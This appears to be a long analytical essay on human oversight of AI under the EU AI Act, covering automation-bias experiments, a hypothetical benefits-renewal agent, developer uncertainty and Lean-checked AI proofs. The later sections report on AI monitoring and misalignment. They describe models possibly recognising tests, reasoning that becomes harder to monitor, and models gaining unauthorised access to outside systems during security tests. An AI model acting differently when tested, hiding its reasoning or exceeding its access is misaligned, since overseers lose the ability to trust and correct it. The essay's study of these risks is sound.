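Warning people about an AI's errors can work when they are able to do the task themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 university students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by which of two colours covered more of the image. An AI advised them on 60 samples. It was always wrong about the ten with a particular 40:60 mix of colours and right about the rest.

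Some students read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, the groups' error rates were 13, 20 and 29 per cent. Only the difference between the first group and the uninformed one was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task. Reading that 20 per cent were wrong did not measurably harm the first group's performance on the other samples. The published rates imply that students in this group would get about two of the 60 samples wrong, compared with the AI's ten, so they easily met the condition for being useful overseers.

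Yet the students barely needed the AI. In a later experiment, a more general warning reduced the errors caused by the AI, but people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The uninformed students followed the AI's bad advice the most, even though they estimated its error rate more accurately than either of the other groups. When asked afterwards, they put it at 22 per cent, and the true rate was 17 per cent. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong therefore didn't protect them. The warning may have helped the other students mainly because it came first and made them look at the samples more carefully.

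### Telling people where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested more specific information. Their experiment used the hotel reviews and birds mentioned above, as well as satellite images. They divided 225 online participants among the three tasks, with some working alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI plus notes on where it performed badly. Everyone with an AI read that it was 90 per cent accurate, but it was right on only 73 per cent of the 30 items they saw. The notes appeared next to the ten items on which it did badly. For example, participants might read that it was only 20 per cent accurate for that type of item.

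Participants who had the AI and the notes did significantly better than those working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people already scored about 90 per cent without help. The benefit was clearest for two similar species of woodpecker. People who had only the AI tended to accept its mistakes, while those who also had the notes corrected many of them.

In the review task, the notes did not improve accuracy on the items they described. This is surprising because each review was either genuine or fake, so participants who read that the AI was right 20 per cent of the time could have reversed its answer every time and been right about 80 per cent of the time. Apparently they didn't think of this or didn't dare, and they had no good way to judge the reviews themselves. They did rely on the AI more for the items without a note, where it was 95 per cent accurate. Knowing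 a system's limits can therefore improve results by showing people when to accept its answers. The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed smaller effects.

Researchers have also tried teaching people a system's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that this improved accuracy on images of road traffic, where people and the AI were each about 79 per cent accurate on their own. General practice with the task did not significantly help. On exam questions, the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people. People using it scored around 75 per cent, slightly above the AI alone, and the lessons made no difference.

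These experiments suggest that telling people where an AI fails helps if they can find a better answer themselves. For example, knowing that an AI can't distinguish woodpeckers helps a person who can tell them apart.

#### Professionals who knew that an AI discriminated

People also have to want to use what they know. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

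Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. This group also saw a separate grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being male, so anyone who objected to a grade could have discounted it.

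The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when either AI clearly preferred an applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This was still enough to change the outcome. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

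The experiment is good evidence that a warning and an explanation don't prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence that the professionals failed to understand either one, because most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. As in the Robodebt scheme, the problem may have been people's goals. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

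People's choices can also closely follow a biased AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. According to the headline, their choices mirrored the bias.

### Explaining individual outputs

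Older experiments gave little support to the idea that explanations help overseers see when an output rests on bad reasons. Cabrera and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people were worse at noticing a model's errors when they could see how it worked, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Walter (2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Biermann and others whose participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions successes, including British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays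 of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or self-contradictory explanations. A source or a contradiction gives the reader something to check, while a fluent explanation mostly makes an answer more persuasive. The dosing tool works more like a source because it shows the doctor the relevant row of a guideline.

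Getting people to rely on an AI less is easier than helping them judge when to rely on it. The same summary describes a 400-person test of three other measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's confidence was low, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds mixed results for such measures and notes that researchers often ignore task difficulty.

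An explanation may even reduce an expert's advantage. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label without its reasoning, 66 per cent of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent of the public's. When it also gave its reasoning, the two groups' error rates no longer differed significantly.

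### General knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject

Many training courses teach people about AI in general but not about the system they will oversee. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how this general knowledge relates to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, within seven or ten seconds, whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing a suggestion, right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst.

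People with the least background in AI switched to the AI's answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them careful.

This interpretation is plausible, but the data do not fully establish it. The researchers measured people's background rather than assigning it, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The index also depended more on familiarity and experience than on tested knowledge, because the two quiz questions were so hard that only 25 people got both fully right. The switching rates also combine switches to right and wrong answers, so someone who switches less may be ignoring good advice. Information about the particular system had little effect. Telling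 people that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training", rather than that it was still being tested, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors in the group given flawed recommendations scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.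 The course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no group of untrained doctors.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson using a task in which people rank items by their usefulness for survival. The lesson did not significantly improve their final rankings. One difficulty was that the assistant's advice depended on the user's first attempt, and the more of the user's mistakes it repeated, the worse its advice was. An overseer in this position introduces some of the errors she is supposed to catch, and she could not identify those errors from a manual listing the system's general limits.

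Knowing the subject helps overseers more reliably, but doesn't protect them completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The initial run of correct suggestions probably made these errors more likely by building trust in the system, much as drills had done with the Patriot crews.

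### Practice with feedback

People can learn how far to trust an AI if they quickly find out when it was wrong. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each piece of advice from a language model. Within a few rounds, they adjusted how much they relied on the model to match its accuracy. The researchers warn that such quick and clear feedback may be unusual. Someone who follows bad career advice, for example, may not find out for years.

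Practice without feedback can fail to improve oversight, or even make it worse. The tissue-sample students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy got used to it during the assisted task, but nobody told them when it was wrong. They followed its wrong advice more often in the second half of the task than in the first.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a task closer to current work with AI agents. They had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six Python tasks using a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28 per cent) in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51 per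 cent) in the next three.

The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks alone don't explain the improvement. But every participant got feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Participants' confidence also barely changed after feedback. Their average rating on these tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09 on five-point scales, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

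The effect of other feedback faded quickly. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an occasional visible error will not keep people careful for long.

Programming skill mattered here as well. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing someone to oversee a coding agent should therefore probably prefer a good programmer who rarely uses agents to a weaker one who uses them every day.

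### What Article 14 would favour

Article 14 covers three of these kinds of help. Overseers must be enabled to understand a system's relevant limitations, which is a reason to tell them where the system fails, and the instructions must also state its accuracy. The point on automation bias is a reason to give warnings like those in the tissue-sample experiments. The point on interpreting outputs is a reason to provide explanations, although these have the weakest experimental support of the three unless they give the overseer something to check.

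Article 14 does not mention practice with feedback, but a provider could offer it, for example by showing the recruiter which planted errors she had missed. Her employer could do the same as part of the training that Article 26 requires. Article 26 also requires competence, which could include being good at the job. A recruiter who can judge engineers is better placed to correct a program's shortlist of engineers than one who has only learnt about the program.

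An inspector testing an overseer would have to count both the errors the overseer finds and the correct outputs she wrongly overrides. In the opening example, a colleague who found only 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly overrode 1 per cent of the correct outputs would lower the total number of errors from 50 to about 40.

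## General-purpose agents whose capacities are not fully known

In most of these experiments, researchers could have given the overseer an accurate list of the AI's weak points, because they had measured or created those weak points. Such a list may not exist for an AI agent, a system that plans its own steps and acts through other software to reach a goal.

Suppose a city's benefits office buys two programs. One is a classifier that marks scanned payslips as readable or unreadable. The other is an agent, built on a general-purpose language model, that renews housing benefit. It reads the claimant's file, looks up her income in a payroll database, writes to her if a document is missing, calculates the new amount and changes the payment.

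### Why an agent's limits are hard to list

The classifier takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers. A tester can run 2,000 old payslips through it, sort the errors by print quality, handwriting and language, and fit the results on a page. The sample may miss some faults, but everyone knows that any mistake will put a payslip in the wrong pile.

The agent's mistakes can take many more forms. If it chooses among eight actions at each step, ten steps allow more than a billion sequences. Nearly all are senseless, but a tester cannot predict which sensible one the agent will choose when something unusual happens. Even if each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are unrelated, about 18 per cent of 20-step renewals will contain at least one wrong step. The agent may correct some of these errors later, so a tester cannot work out the share of wrong payments from the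 error rate per step.

An agent's success in one place may also reveal little about how it will perform in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost and at one point offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. Current models are far more capable, but the loss there is still a useful warning because the system had not changed between the two offices.

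Some of an agent's tasks have no agreed standard of success. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. A provider can report how often the agent agrees with experienced caseworkers, but that does not measure how often it is right.

### From the instructions to the caseworker's screen

Here is roughly what the provider of the benefits agent could put in its instructions, with invented figures.

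| Subject | What the provider can write | Where its knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Renewing housing benefit | What the agent does when a claimant writes about something else |
| Actions | A full list of the records it can read and the letters and payments it can send or change | The combinations in which it will use them |
| Accuracy | It agreed with caseworkers on 97 per cent of 3,000 test renewals | Renewals unlike those in the test |
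| Known failures | It misreads handwritten payslips and confuses relatives at one address | Failures that no tester has provoked |
| The language model | Whatever the model's developer has disclosed | How the model behaves with this office's records and tools |

One Monday the payroll database is down. The agent searches the claimant's file, finds a salary in a nine-month-old email from when she worked full time, and uses that figure. The caseworker's screen shows "Income confirmed. Payment reduced from €412 to €230." It doesn't mention the email, which appears in the log at step 19 of 34.

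The caseworker has seen the words "income confirmed" on hundreds of sound renewals. To catch this error, she would have to know that the agent may use an old email when the database fails. The provider could not warn her because it had never tested an outage, and the model's developer had never seen the payroll database. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting. Unlike the Patriot crews, who lacked knowledge that the Army had in its test reports, the caseworker needed knowledge that nobody had.

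### When an agent counts as high-risk

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the Act does not define an agent. In their reading, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. For example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds is normally not high-risk, but it becomes so if a company uses it in credit decisions. The benefits agent is clearly high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

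A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its provider may not have any particular use in mind. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a developer whose instructions explain how to connect its agent to a benefits system could not avoid high-risk status by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service.

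If the developer consistently excludes such uses and the city uses the agent to renew benefits anyway, the city takes on a provider's duties, like the employer who pastes CVs into a chatbot. The exclusion would usually free the developer from having to tell the city about the agent's known limitations. The city would then have to write the instructions for its own caseworkers while knowing less about the model than anyone else in the supply chain.

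The city may not notice that this has happened. A caseworker who uses a general office agent to draft letters might one day ask it whether a family still qualifies for help.

### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes people can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and can halt an agent or reverse what it has done. They consider this control hard to establish for agents, which work at superhuman speed and may interact with each other. An automatic shut-off works only if someone has specified beforehand which events should trigger it, and reversal requires a safe state to return to.

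The benefits office would have trouble both stopping the agent and reversing its actions. The caseworker can restore the €412 payment, but she cannot take back the letter about the reduction, which may already have led the claimant to give up her flat. Pressing a "stop" button may not be safe either, because claimants whose renewals are unfinished at the end of the month may get nothing.

The point about real time is less convincing. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "duly monitor" a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a regulator might accept a review each evening before payments go out. That review would not help the caseworker with the old email, though, because she still wouldn't know what to look for. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they argue, as Punzi and colleagues do for hiring software, that the Act does not make model developers disclose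 enough.

They also read the Act as not requiring deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe those measures. But they are right that it's unclear how far this duty extends to complex oversight arrangements.

Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, and so cannot lawfully be on the market. Behavioural drift is a change in an agent's behaviour during use, for example as it accumulates memories of earlier cases. If nobody can trace the drift, nobody can tell whether the agent is still the system that the provider assessed or has changed so much that it needs a new assessment.

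This conclusion does not cover a benefits agent that runs on a fixed version of its model and starts each claim with an empty memory. Nathan Wood made a similar distinction when he excluded weapons that keep learning in the field. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, but their argument does not depend on the date.

They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the benefits agent, the provider can fill in this row of the table more completely than any other. The caseworker would learn from an inventory that the agent can read old emails and reduce payments, but not when an old email will lead it to reduce a payment.

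### Oversight before the agent acts

If a caseworker cannot follow 34 steps for each of several hundred claims a day, she could instead set limits on the agent beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The leader would gain little from having the agent if she approved every reply, but if she only looks at overall patterns once a month, she may find out too late that it has shared a student's unpublished results.

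Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" for the agent to work within before it starts. The agenda is a structured set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, which specify when the agent must hand a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the reasons the agent gave, and revises the agenda for the next round. They present this as a complement to stepping in during use, since the escalation conditions determine when she does so.

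They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, which divides the job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. The more a machine does alone, the harder it is to monitor, and the more the supervisor depends on the other stages. Managers of people face a similar problem, but they can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters. An AI agent has no professional background to draw on, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. So the agenda has to spell out much that a new employee would pick up from colleagues.

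Anticipatory oversight requires more foresight than approving individual outputs does, but less understanding of each output. An agenda for the benefits office might say that the agent must never reduce a payment without a caseworker's approval, should preferably ask claimants rather than guess, and must hand over any claim in which two records disagree about income. The third rule would not have caught the old email, because the database was down and there was only one record. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. If nobody thought about outages, the failure was in the specification. If the agenda said "verify income" and the agent treated an old email as verification, the rule was presumably mistranslated into behaviour.

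The rule about reductions, by contrast, protects the claimant even if nobody has foreseen an outage. It protects her best if the payment system blocks any reduction that lacks a caseworker's approval. If the rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the office has to know how reliably the agent follows instructions. Nannini and colleagues similarly discuss using controls outside the model to keep an agent's privileges to a minimum. Such limits restrict the harm that unexpected behaviour can do, much as open sea does for a poorly understood munition.

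Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That is reasonable for someone who chose to let an agent handle her correspondence. It is less reasonable for a caseworker whose city bought the agent, because she could not have taken precautions against a failure the provider had never found. The official who approved the purchase had more opportunity to take precautions and could have decided not to buy the agent.

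### What the developers themselves do not know

The company that trained the model may not be able to fill these gaps. Recent outside reviews suggest that even leading developers, who can test their models before release and examine how they work inside, are unsure how the models behave and what they can do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate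 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report rather than new tests of the models.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these gaps in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second possibility matters for any provider, because test results are a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

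How capable a model is can be uncertain too. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged whether its models could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered later models, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data by then, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers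 at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

These reviews concern catastrophic risks, while the caseworker's problem is more ordinary. A developer can be unsure about catastrophic risks and still know very well how its model reads a payslip. But Anthropic could not settle some basic questions about its models, even though it has better access to them than any firm that builds a benefits agent on top of one.

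Overseers may also get less help from an agent's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace that reasoning as a source of evidence. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

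OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In the benefits office, a newer model's log might still list the old email at step 19 but no longer include the agent's reason for using it.

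An overseer therefore cannot understand more about the system than the provider can tell her, at least when she starts. The provider can pass on only what it has found out and what the model's developer has disclosed, and the developer does not know everything about the model either. Article 14 requires providers only to "enable" understanding, but a provider cannot enable a caseworker to understand what nobody yet knows. She may later discover things the provider never knew, as the bank officer did from years of complaints, but only from failures that have already affected someone.

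### Narrow use, logs and staged testing

A provider could reply that nobody needs to understand everything a model can do. If an office uses the agent for one task, keeps logs and expands its use in stages, the caseworker may learn enough to oversee the agent as her office uses it.

Narrow use is the most convincing part of this. The provider can fix the version of the model, clear its memory between claims and give it only the tools it needs for renewals. It can test those tools properly, including what happens when each one fails. The office can keep the rule that a caseworker approves every reduction. If the office handles 40,000 renewals a year and 5,000 of them are reductions, that is about 20 reductions per working day. A caseworker could check the income behind each one herself, and would hardly need to know the agent's faults. But she would miss claimants whose payments should have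 risen and did not.

Instructions could support this by listing the tasks the provider has tested and marking all others as unknown. This is easier and more honest than listing an agent's limitations. A deployer who used the agent for an untested task would then be departing from the instructions, which Article 26 forbids.

Logs are more useful for investigating a known type of failure than for discovering a new one. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts identified three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. In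 August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

The logs did contain the evidence, which is reassuring. But the investigators knew what they were looking for, and even then one incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In the wider search, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 90 working years. Anyone who relies on such a search has to trust the model that did the reading, which raises the same question of what the overseer knows about that model. The benefits office could easily search its own logs for incomes taken from emails, but only after somebody had thought that this might happen.

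In staged testing, the office might begin with 200 renewals that caseworkers also decide themselves, without seeing the agent's results, and then move on to larger numbers. This gives the caseworkers the prompt feedback that helped people in the experiments. Because the claims are real, it also reduces the worry that the agent behaves well only in tests. Staged testing can still miss rare failures. If 3,000 renewals pass without a serious error, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but that could still mean up to 40 serious errors a year among 40,000 renewals. This estimate holds only if future claims resemble the tested ones and nobody updates the model.

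In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time, although they depended on properties that might not last. So the reply succeeds for an agent that only renews housing benefit, and the caseworker could probably understand enough to satisfy Article 14, but this restriction gives up most of what makes the agent general-purpose. If the office then asks the same agent to handle disability claims, which can depend on a doctor's letter or a bad month, the caseworker will know very little about where it fails until someone has tested it on those claims too.

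## Mathematical results produced by AI that few people can follow

AI systems now produce mathematical results that hardly anyone can follow, and mathematicians accept many of them for good reasons. Those reasons show what a person can base approval on when she does not fully understand what she is approving. This makes mathematics a useful comparison, although no human-oversight law requires anyone to understand a proof. Article 14 covers hiring software and benefits agents but not theorems, and a mathematician may lawfully publish a proof she cannot follow.

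On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof had a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the text felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

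### How a machine checks a proof

An OpenAI result from 24 November 2026 is easier to explain. It concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. Phones and MRI scanners compute it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a method from 1965 that takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, about N√(log N) operations are enough and no method can use fewer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model counts "gates", each of which forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

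The paper is 41 pages long and builds on a companion paper, so few people could check it by reading. OpenAI therefore also supplied a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines this as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. With Lean, it works like this:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's programming language.
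2. Someone, now often an AI, writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof. It accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and the earlier steps.

If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the proof's author is dishonest or often wrong. The bank officer with a risk score of 0.5, by contrast, has to consider how reliable the model usually is.

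Other people can also repeat the check without following the argument. Within a day of the release, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt OpenAI's formal proof on a desktop-class Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added axioms. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, Lean rejected it.

### What a person must still understand

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The attempt looks right, but it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because a false statement has no valid proof,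 but a slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

Suppose OpenAI's definition had allowed a gate to add up any number of values instead of two. Each of the N outputs would then need only one gate. The claim that N√(log N) gates are enough would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept it. A reader who knew what a gate should be could spot the mistake in a minute without looking at the proof. Lean would also have exposed this particular mistake, because it would have rejected the separate claim that no method can use fewer gates. According to Maier, the actual definitions are short and readable, and they match the paper.

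Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false and so impossible to prove, but it gives less assurance than reading the definitions.

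Sometimes the formal statement is not the advertised theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, the main formal theorem is only a corollary from the paper. *The Footprint Moved*, by Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar problem on Artificial Wasteland's website. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files prove.

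Formal proof still gives protection against errors. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from the October release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

The written proof can also differ from the checked one, because an AI that translates an argument into Lean may change it to get it accepted. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem is still proved, provided its formal statement is right, but someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

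A person who wants to use a theorem also has to know what it is about. The Fourier result uses a model of computation that counts gates but not the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is much of the running time in practice. Maier estimates that, with a million samples, the new method would at best need a quarter to a fifth of the operations. A hospital manager who read that OpenAI had beaten the FFT and expected faster MRI scans would be mistaken, even though the proof is correct.

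### Can people trust the checker?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted it because of a programming error. A week-old version of Nanoda, a checker independently written in another programming language, also accepted it because of an unrelated error. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after the bug was reported. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

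Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it is consistent. This rules out programming errors in the checker itself, though not in the software that compiles and runs it. In November mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Anthropic's model Claude had written con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so AI had produced both the proof and one of the programs that checked it. But Lean's official kernel had checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so the process was less circular than it sounds.

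Most mathematicians need only functional knowledge of proof checkers: they should know to run current versions of more than one and to look for added axioms. A few specialists need a mechanistic understanding of the kernel, and everyone benefits when one of them finds an error. An approver can therefore accept the Fourier theorem if she understands the statement thoroughly and the checker roughly, even if she understands none of the proof.

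### Following a proof that AI found

Mathematicians can also work on an AI's proof until people can follow it. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the points in a network, such as the cables that join a group of towns. For decades researchers looked for a method that finds one without making random choices, and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) provides such a method.

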